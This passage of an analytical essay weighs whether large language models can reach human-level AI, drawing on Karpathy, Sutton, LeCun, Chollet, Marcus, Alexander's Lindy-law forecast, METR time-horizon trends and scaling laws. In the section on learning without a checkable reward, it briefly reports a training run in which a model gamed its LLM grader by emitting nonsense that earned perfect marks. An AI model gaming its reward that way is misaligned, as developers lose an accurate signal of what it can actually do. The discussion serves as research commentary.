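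Patel objected that the human genome is far too small to hold the settings of a brain, so evolution must have supplied mainly a method of learning and very little knowledge. He put the genome at three gigabytes, but its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 0.75 gigabytes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 140. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pretraining also supplies a method of learning. As a network learns to predict text, it picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for spotting and continuing patterns it has never seen. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep those procedures as a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters.

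The evolution reply therefore explains part of the gap, but a real deficit remains, because the learning method that children inherit needs far fewer examples to form a general idea. LLMs do memorise data quickly. According to Karpathy, a model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, which no person can do. He suspects that this memory is a handicap, since people who can't memorise everything have to look for patterns. He also blames the data, because a typical page in a pretraining set is junk.

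The same comparison can support optimism. The programmer George Hotz had forecast that current methods would level off because mediocre data makes mediocre models. He withdrew that forecast in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), and now thinks the brain's small intake of data shows how much room there is for improvement. The brain does show that learning from so little data is physically possible, but not that a transformer can do it, so it is weaker evidence for the LLM paradigm than for AI in general.

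Models' inefficient use of training data is tolerable where text is plentiful, because a developer pays for pretraining once and can then copy the model millions of times. It is a greater obstacle where little data exists, as in a new scientific field or a single small firm.

### Coping with the truly new

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can be very skilled at a task because its training covered every variation, as a student can pass an exam by memorising old papers. Chollet uses "intelligence" only for how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He has described LLMs as huge stores of reusable procedures, which work well if the store contains the right one. Word prediction gives this picture some support, because it rewards a network for continuing text the way people usually do. Karpathy had this kind of trouble with nanochat,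 because the models had learned the standard component too thoroughly to adapt to an unusual design.

Models also tend to repeat themselves. Karpathy said that ChatGPT had about three jokes. Any one answer looks reasonable, but ten answers to the same question are nearly the same. He calls this silent collapse, and it gets worse if a model trains on its own output. A system that repeats itself like this would be poor at suggesting ideas that nobody has had.

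Results from 2026 make the stronger versions of this argument difficult to maintain, because it is hard to see how a system could achieve them all by retrieving stored answers. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and AI systems have proved major results in mathematics. Karpathy's agent improved training code without knowing in advance what would help. geohot says Gemini 4 Neon is the first model to beat him at writing kernels, which are small programs that get the most out of a graphics processor.

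These results count less against Javed's version of the argument. He is interested in how people reach a new way of looking at a subject, as Einstein did, and thinks they form new concepts from experience and then plan with them. Elite athletes do something similar on a small scale when they invent names for movements that only they distinguish. A researcher who proposes a new concept has to judge whether it is worth having, whereas a player of an unfamiliar game has to discover rules that someone has already set.

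### Planning over long spans

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against long plans. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a small probability e of taking the answer off course, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. The probability of a good answer with n tokens is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, the model succeeds on 37% of 1,000-token answers and less than 0.01% of 10,000-token answers. On these assumptions, long answers will almost always fail unless errors are extremely rare.

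The calculation is right, but it assumes that errors are permanent, and reasoning models can correct theirs. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes how reinforcement learning on checkable problems led models, without being shown how, to break problems into steps and go back and forth between approaches. The best models' time horizon of about 40 hours suggests that they rely heavily on correcting errors. If each minute of the human's work counts as one step, a 40-hour task has 2,400 steps. A model that could never correct an error would have to go wrong on fewer than about one step in 3,500 to complete half of such tasks. It is much more likely that the models make many mistakes and correct them.

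Sutton raised a different objection when he told Sequoia Capital that no AI system has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. His reasons were that the systems that master Go are given the rules, and that in mathematics a proof checker determines which steps are legal. His claim is wrong in general. MuZero, a DeepMind system from 2019, learned for itself how positions in Go, chess and Atari games develop, and used what it had learned to look ahead. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to a more defensible one, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself. Someone planning a trip to another city thinks of taking a plane, not of muscle movements. An LLM can make the same plan because people have written about planes. It is still unclear whether an LLM could invent a useful abstraction for a kind of work that nobody has described.

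Of the five abilities, planning has improved most clearly with more training. It is still uncertain how far the improvement extends, because a working week is short compared with a doctoral project, and most of the tests are software tasks.

### Learning without a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning is wasteful even when a computer can check the answer. Karpathy, who calls it "sucking supervision through a straw", describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and reaches the right answer in three of them. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including the wrong turns.

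A model gets little information from being told only whether an attempt was right. If 3% of attempts succeed, the result of one attempt provides about 0.2 bits on average. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is one bit per 50,000 tokens of work, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. People learn much more from each attempt because they review what they did and work out which parts helped. Patel gave the example of an entrepreneur who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded, but has learned a great deal along the way.

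For a judgment task, there isn't even an automatic yes or no. Developers can use another LLM to grade the work, but training will lead the model to exploit flaws in the grader. Karpathy described a training run in which the rewards suddenly became perfect, as if the model could solve any math problem. Its solutions started sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", which the grader gave full marks because it had not been trained on such text. Developers can train the grader to reject this kind of nonsense, but other kinds will still get high marks. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for hundreds.

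Models should therefore improve fastest at verifiable tasks, and they do. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports the same pattern from a talk that Karpathy gave in 2026. According to *No Priors*, tmfnk's notes on a podcast from March 2026, Karpathy said that the best models felt like a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at the same time. He also said that when he asked for a joke, they still told the one about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up, as they had four years earlier.

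Models have improved more slowly at judgment tasks, though Anthropic's models have become better at designing evaluations. geohot expects developers to fix the environments in which models practise. That could turn many judgment tasks into verifiable ones, such as running a simulated shop for a year. It would help little with choosing a research question, because a simulation would have to contain the facts that the research is meant to discover.

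### Critics who disagree about the remedy

Sutton, LeCun, Chollet and Gary Marcus all think LLMs are insufficient, but they would replace or supplement them in different ways. Sutton wants agents that learn throughout their lives from their own actions. He distrusts human input so much that he calls synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake". He argues that the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it. Javed adds that a person still has to decide which synthetic data is good. For example, people can't write a training set for flying a drone by echolocation if nobody knows how to do it.

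Marcus, by contrast, wants more built-in human knowledge. He argues that neural networks fail on unusual cases because they lack explicit symbols. A program that doubles x works for any number, while a network that has learned doubling from examples may fail on numbers far outside their range. In 2020 he proposed combining neural networks with symbolic rules and stored knowledge. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports Marcus's view that LLM agents were "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and would never do what companies promised. Programming agents have since done much of what was promised. But they write and run code, which is a symbolic tool, so Marcus can reply that they succeeded by partly adopting the approach he had recommended.

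LeCun proposes networks that learn from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next, rather than every pixel or word. He left Meta to found a company that works on this idea. Chollet favours using neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by "five to 10 years" because LLMs absorbed the field's attention (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). If he is right, the alternatives would be further advanced had more researchers worked on them, but that doesn't mean LLMs will stop improving.

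These four verdicts make a weaker combined case than they seem to, because Marcus wants to build in the kind of human knowledge that Sutton wants to remove. At least one of them is probably wrong about what LLMs are missing.

A survey of 475 people, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, found similar doubts among researchers in general. The Decoder reports that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. According to Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, most respondents thought that AI would also need a large dose of symbolic methods. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions about robots and embodiment (AAAI, 2025), so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. They also answered before the coding agents of December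 2025 appeared.

The wording of the question matters even more than the date. The 76% could include researchers who think that scaling alone won't produce AGI but that LLMs with better memory and new kinds of training will. Those researchers would reject the conclusion that LLMs are a dead end.

### Whether more training could supply the missing abilities

The third premise is ambiguous in the same way. If "more of the same training" means only more text and more parameters, the premise is plausible, but developers have been adding other kinds of training for years. If the phrase covers every extension that keeps a pretrained transformer at the core, the premise matters much more but is much harder to support.

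Past lists of missing abilities give some idea of how reliable the premise is. A list made in 2023 could have included the four abilities on which GPT-4 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. By 2025 GPT-5 had made substantial gains on all of them except long-term memory storage. Some of the gains came from reinforcement learning and from training on images and sound, so those gains count against the premise only in its broader sense, which is the sense the doubtful reading depends on.

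Storage was the exception because a network with frozen parameters can't store anything new in them, however well it was trained. The premise is therefore strongest where someone can identify a part of the mechanism that further training doesn't change. Long plans and unfamiliar puzzles had no such obstacle, and models improved at both. Learning from little data may have one, if gradient descent itself is at fault, but nobody has proved this. For judgment tasks, the obstacle is the lack of a good reward, which people can partly supply by grading the work, at considerable cost.

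Training might partly solve even the problem of memory. Patel suggested that models would develop continual learning by themselves if reinforcement learning covered many sessions and rewarded them for remembering. Karpathy was doubtful, because a model starts each session from the same state. His objection applies to memory stored in the model's parameters, but an agent that can keep files could still learn, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to write notes that help it a month later. This would improve its notes but would not give it the kind of skill that comes from practice.

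Patel also defended LLMs more broadly in a reply to Sutton on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that imitation and learning from experience aren't opposites. He likens next-token prediction to reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, and says it makes a model competent enough to start earning rewards on longer tasks. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still a useful stage for civilisation. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that work much as Sutton recommends. In that case, the third premise could be true but make little difference, because a system that lacks an ability might still invent another system that has it.

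Karpathy's two-day experiment is a small step in that direction, but it had an easy target because the agent could measure after each change whether training had improved. Javed expects a new kind of learning algorithm to perform worse than existing ones at first, and he thinks this is why large companies avoid the work. An agent that kept only changes that helped immediately would discard such an algorithm.

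## How long a new approach would take if one is needed

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that human-level AI need not be far off even if critics are right that LLMs will stop short of it. Many people assume it would be, since someone would first have to invent a replacement. Alexander asks how long an invention of the necessary size is likely to take.

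The size of the missing invention depends on how much of the present approach is wrong. Alexander expects human-level AI to use neural networks because the brain is a network of neurons, and he thinks it will probably use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He notes that LeCun rejects LLMs but not deep learning, and that Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The missing invention should therefore be about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, or modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. From those ages he gets a median wait of nine or sixteen years, and a 25% chance that the invention comes within three or five. Many believers in LLMs expect human-level AI to take about that long anyway. He thinks the wait could be even shorter because the field keeps gaining researchers, and that labs could use a new method quickly because they already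 have the computers.

### Where the numbers come from

Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. His figures follow if we are looking at the transformer era at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age and T its total length, so that the fraction a/T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The era lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). Hence

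P(at least t more years) = a / (a + t)

The probability is one half when t = a, so the median is a. It is three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance that the era ends within a/3 years. There is also a 25% chance that it lasts more than another 3a years, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. Alexander mentions only the 25% chance of an early end.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this reasoning famous by applying it to the Berlin Wall. Caves (2000) showed in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that it can't be valid in general. For a woman on her 50th birthday, it gives a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. We know these chances are far too high because we know how long people live. Predicting something's future from its age requires some prior belief about how long such things last.

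Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out which beliefs make the formula correct. One is complete ignorance about the total length, so that 10 to 100 years is as likely as 100 to 1,000. This fits AI research poorly, because people know a good deal about it. Ord's other set of assumptions fits better. Suppose a breakthrough is equally likely in every year, but nobody knows how likely. Each year without one is then evidence that the chance is low. If all rates up to some high maximum seemed equally plausible at the start, the estimate soon approaches a/(a + t). This version doesn't require 2026 to be a random moment. It surely isn't one, because people ask what will replace LLMs only because LLMs have become so important.

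Even where the formula is fair, its estimates are imprecise. Ord shows that if people used a thing's age to guess its remaining life at every moment of its existence, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but many would be far off. Gott's 95% range for remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for the transformer is 12 weeks to 351 years.

Alexander's conclusion also goes further than the formula, which estimates when the next invention as big as the transformer will come. That invention might not be the one human-level AI needs. If human-level AI needs two such inventions, Ord's assumption of a constant but unknown rate gives a probability of (t/(a + t))² that both come within t years. Needing two inventions instead of one lowers the chance of having them within three years from 25% to 6%, and raises the median wait from 9 years to about 22.

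### Which invention to count from

The estimate depends heavily on which past invention the missing one resembles. Alexander's list of milestones also includes multi-layer networks in 1967 and reasoning models in 2024. The table applies his rule to four of the milestones.

| Latest invention of the required size | Median wait | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 83% |
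| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 14% |

Using several milestones at once seems less arbitrary. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive a formula for this. If S events have happened in the T years since the first of them, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

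(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With one event, this is Alexander's rule. With deep learning and the transformer as the two events, T is 16 and the median wait is 6.6 years. Adding the 1967 networks raises the median to 15 years, because the long gap before 2010 then counts too. The estimate therefore still depends on a choice, which is now where to begin the list.

A sceptic could object to counting milestones. People have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when the field got its name, and no method has produced it. Under Laplace's rule of succession, seventy years without success imply a one-in-eight chance of success in the next ten. Even that may be too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that such rules usually overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, because they start by giving the event an even chance of happening in the first period.

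The 2017 and 2010 rows best fit the critics' complaints, since LeCun and Marcus place the mistake at about that depth. This is their judgment, and nobody can check it until someone has corrected the mistake.

### More researchers, harder discoveries

Later discoveries in a field are often harder than early ones. Alexander argues that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. He adds that AI has gained researchers unusually fast.

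The median wait depends heavily on whether discoveries get harder as the field grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI researchers doubles every three years. If the formula counts researcher-years instead of calendar years, the field would match all its effort since 2017 in another 2.7 years, and the median wait would fall from nine years to 2.7. If discoveries become harder as fast as the workforce grows, the median returns to nine years. An older report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy treated years, researcher-years and computing power as alternative ways to count failed attempts at human-level AI. His central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was about 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. He wrote before the recent successes of LLMs, so his probabilities are out of date, but their spread shows how much the estimate depends on the unit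 used.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much individual discoveries improved the efficiency of training language models. By an earlier estimate, better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read a text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By their extrapolation, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

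If so, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of ideas came from one, the 2017 transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more computers. Genewein and colleagues argue instead that efficiency has come mainly from many small changes. The LSTM experiments are more direct evidence, but they used models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. If the extrapolation from them is right, a larger workforce has mostly produced small improvements, and Alexander can't assume that it will bring the next advance as important as the transformer sooner.

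Alexander also says that companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. Most of the new researchers are therefore not looking for one, which is another problem with relying on the growing headcount. Researchers' focus on LLMs may be starting to change. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had worked on LLMs for more than seven years. He felt that only applications remained, so he left his doctorate and founded a company to work on something else.

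AI may itself help find a new approach. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects LLMs to help about as much as earlier research tools such as Google did. He points out that a simple idea can go undiscovered for decades, as when researchers were confused about cause and effect until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. AI has since found proofs that people had failed to find, so it might also find such an idea sooner. But a better learning method is harder to recognise than a proof if its advantage appears only at great scale.

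### From invention to use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that time to building bigger models, a step companies wouldn't have to repeat for a new approach. The figures support him. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. A lab that believed in a new method could now give it that increase all at once.

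But the transformer also needed further inventions. Alexander lists training on human preferences in 2022 and reasoning in 2024, without which it would only have continued text. A successor might need its own equivalents, and it might not be able to use existing data centres. The possible paradigm shifts that Genewein and colleagues mention include analog computing and neurons that communicate in brief pulses, both of which may need different chips. A full five-year lag would raise Alexander's median estimate for a transformer-sized invention from 9 years to 14, and his 25th percentile from 3 years to 8.

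Byrnes thinks a brain-like method could learn to human level on a single gaming graphics card, and that going from unimpressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. His main evidence is that the brain's design fits into a small genome and yet lets people learn almost any job. This shows that an efficient method exists, but his figures depend on his own opinions about what the brain computes. He still puts human-level AI "probably 5–25 years" away, because someone has to discover the method first.

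Alexander also claims that a new paradigm would probably start at whatever level LLMs had reached and improve as fast as they did. Reasoning models did this in 2024, but they were LLMs with extra training, so they kept everything the LLMs had learned. A replacement built from scratch would start without that knowledge, and Javed's expectation that new learning algorithms will perform worse at first would apply to it fully. Alexander's claim is therefore plausible for extensions of LLMs but doubtful for replacements, which are what his argument is about.

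### The candidates in 2026

If a large transformer pretrained on text has to stay at the core, the leading candidates for extending it are better memory, continual learning, and closer links to symbolic tools. Models already use notes as memory, but continual learning inside the parameters is still a research problem. Genewein and colleagues describe the community as "frantically working" on these gaps, so Alexander's point about labs that ignore new ideas doesn't apply here. If an extension is enough, the 2024 row of the table is the closest guide to how long it would take.

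Symbolic methods could either extend LLMs or replace them. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call combining these methods with neural networks the most promising path to robust reasoning, and Scientific American reports that IBM is backing this approach. An LLM that writes proofs for a computer to check is already a mild form of it. A system that relied mainly on symbolic rules rather than text prediction would be a replacement for LLMs, and no such system has yet shown an LLM's breadth.

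World models have attracted better-known scientists than any other replacement for LLMs. LeCun runs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs in San Francisco, and Castricato's company is Overworld. LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", while O'Brien notes that other definitions depend on whether the builder wants to make robots or video games. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026. He hasn't yet shown a system that can do an LLM's work.

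Other groups keep language and change the network. The company Pathway is developing models that reason in the network's internal numbers instead of in words, and that learn from experience. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Pathway's chief executive, who has an interest in the answer. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that older rivals such as Mamba and xLSTM have roughly equalled transformers without clearly beating them, and infers that most gains come from scale. Another replies that all these designs may share the same flaw.

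The brain-like method that Byrnes expects is the furthest from use. He says there are dozens of theories of how the cortex works and that the simulations based on them are toys.

These projects give Alexander some support, because he expects labs to try proposals they already have. The transformer's successor may already exist, since people took years to recognise the transformer's full importance. But he allows labs only "a few months of confusion" to find the right proposal. If a good design can look ordinary in small tests, as the LSTM comparison suggests, labs would have to run many expensive large tests.

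### What remains of the sceptics' case

Alexander's argument doesn't answer any of the objections to LLMs, because it isn't meant to show that they will succeed. It does show that human-level AI need not be decades away if they fail. Sceptics can still argue, more modestly, that a replacement probably won't be ready within ten years. By Alexander's own rule, allowing two years to put the invention to use, the chance that a replacement is ready by then is 47% if it takes an invention as big as the transformer and 33% if it takes one as big as deep learning. Both figures assume that the next big invention is the right one.

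One estimate that doesn't use the rule is lower. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Another replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more people experiment at that scale. Leaving LLMs aside, he thought such reasons justified a probability of no more than about 25% within ten years.

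In 2022 Marcus replied to an essay by Alexander with *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, and his answer was "Probably so". The transformer was then five years old, so the rule would have put the median date for its successor at 2027. Each year without a successor makes that date two years later, so the rule now gives 2035 and will give 2043 if nothing has replaced the transformer by 2030.

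## What the trends in capability and training show

By December 2026, LLMs showed no sign of having stopped improving, so the search for a replacement did not appear urgent. Models were finishing longer software tasks, scoring higher on combined benchmarks and predicting text more accurately than a year before. Several of these gains had sped up since 2024. How much they had sped up is harder to establish, because the answer depends on which tasks, models and texts each measure includes.

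### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began METR's series with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as choosing the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours. METR's contractors, who had about five years' experience on average, spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that lacked human timings.

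Where a task gave a graded score, METR set a pass mark at roughly human performance, so that each of a model's attempts ended as either a success or a failure. METR's success curve becomes a straight line if one takes the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b (ln h − ln t)

As before, t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. A computer finds the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which corresponds to a task length of h / 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be between 18 and 28 minutes.

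The human times are the weakest part of the method. On the longer tasks, contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Because METR leaves out the failures, a task that half the professionals fail can be rated no longer than one they all finish. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. Familiarity with the code matters even more. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software, so a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take a maintainer two to eight.

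Errors like these matter less for the trend. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so it would shift the dates by about a year at the latest pace. But a bias that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

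### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. They also read failed attempts to see what was improving. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues added the longer tasks that produced the latest figure.

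| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The latest estimate lies between the two estimates for recent models, so the table shows a speed-up around 2023 or 2024 and no clear change since.

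Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days with the new collection of tasks and 165 days with the old one. The new tasks lowered the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. Over the 21 months between those two releases, the horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 5.2 months, and 59-fold on the new ones, doubling every 3.6 months. The two collections do not confirm each other independently, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

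The longest tasks are also the least well measured. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of them. The times for the rest are estimates, as are those for the much longer tasks in the November update, according to Newsroom America. If the estimates for week-long tasks were twice as high as they should be, and those for shorter tasks were right, a year of apparent tenfold growth would actually be fivefold growth. The doubling time would then be 5.2 months instead of 3.6, which is still shorter than the seven months in the original paper.

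People who extrapolated the old trend have so far been too cautious. Early in 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, about half of what the best models reached. Kwa and colleagues had expected models to reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the latest rate, they would reach it around the middle of 2027.

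*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. The reasoning is sound, because a company can quickly multiply the share of its computers used for reinforcement learning while that share is small, but afterwards that use can grow only as fast as the total. Reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining have since come to rival pretraining in cost. Yet the November update still shows tenfold growth per year, the same rate the commentary reported in January, though the slowdown may still come in 2027.

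### How well the exponential holds up

By fitting a straight line, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data. They replaced the line with a curve, the same for every AI system, and fitted its shape to the results. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it. The curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that a half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

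To check that the bend was real, they fitted each version to some families of tasks and used it to predict the results on the others. Both new versions were more accurate than the best method METR had tried on all 12 measures. Their estimates differed most from that method's for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range that includes GPT-4. Some of the new horizons for these systems fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

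The flat stretch makes it misleading to count all doublings equally. The horizon doubled about 16 times from GPT-2 to the best models of late 2026, and nearly 4 of those doublings were between 2 and 30 minutes. In the extreme case that those doublings required no extra ability, models would have come 68% of the way to a working-year horizon instead of 74%.

It weakens the exponential trend much less. Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each system's estimated ability against its release date, without converting ability into minutes. Once rescaled, their chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's line therefore seems to follow a steady rise in ability at software tasks, even where its minute values are wrong. Fithian and Nguyen say they don't challenge the exponential growth. The best models have also been far beyond the flat stretch since 2025, so it can't explain their latest gains.

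But the data they used end with tasks of about 30 hours, and the curve may not stay straight beyond that. If it is flat between a week and a month, horizons will jump without much gain in ability, and if it is steep there, horizons will seem to stall while ability keeps rising. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, which holds for software but not everywhere. METR found only a low correlation between the two for questions about videos.

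An exponential can also be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. METR doesn't fit such a curve because it has seen no slowing, and without any slowing, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate of a horizon h with ceiling H is proportional to 1 − h/H, so a horizon at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of the full rate. If the ceiling were 400 hours, the doubling time would so far have lengthened only from 3.6 to 4.0 months, too small a change to detect. The trend is good evidence that progress hasn't slowed yet, but it can't rule out a limit at ten times the present horizon.

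### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more than software tasks. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and came out about 14 months later, a rise of roughly 17 points per year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, this equals a doubling every three and a half months, very close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI derived the 5-point conversion by comparing the two measures, and both include a lot of programming.

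The index also began to rise faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects this with three changes that happened within a few months: more computation when models are used, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. One measure that Epoch AI examined, an index based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models in that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the speed-up may have been greatest in the kinds of work they trained their models to do.

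METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had access to confidential data, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

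The public evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of an ECI-type index for Anthropic's models, on which the recent trend is 29 points per year. A sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment, but a jump with a smaller acceleration would still mean that the pace of progress had less than doubled.

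nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, offered another explanation in November 2026. The slope of the best score in the whole industry roughly doubled in 2024, but this came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry isn't moving four times as fast as before. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have produced both increases, a year apart. If so, one should expect continued growth at the new rate rather than a series of further doublings in speed. This explanation requires fewer assumptions than METR's, though it rests on a small number of models and on none of the confidential data.

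### What scaling laws predict for pretraining loss

Time horizons and benchmark scores describe finished models, after every stage of training. Pretraining loss shows how the first stage alone is improving. In its simplest form, the scaling law for loss is

L = E + A / C^k

C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the training run was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A and k from small runs, and such formulas have predicted the loss of runs that used 300 times as much computing power.

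The exponent k is small, so even a modest reduction in loss takes a large increase in computing power. For illustration, if k is 0.05, a tenfold increase in computing power removes 11% of the loss above E, and another tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss therefore falls by slightly less each year. Steady gains from pretraining require developers to keep multiplying their computing power or find methods that use it more efficiently.

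Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All the models predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, regards training as building a better text compressor, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the loss is in natural logarithms. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half therefore adds 0.69, which is equivalent to 1 bit.

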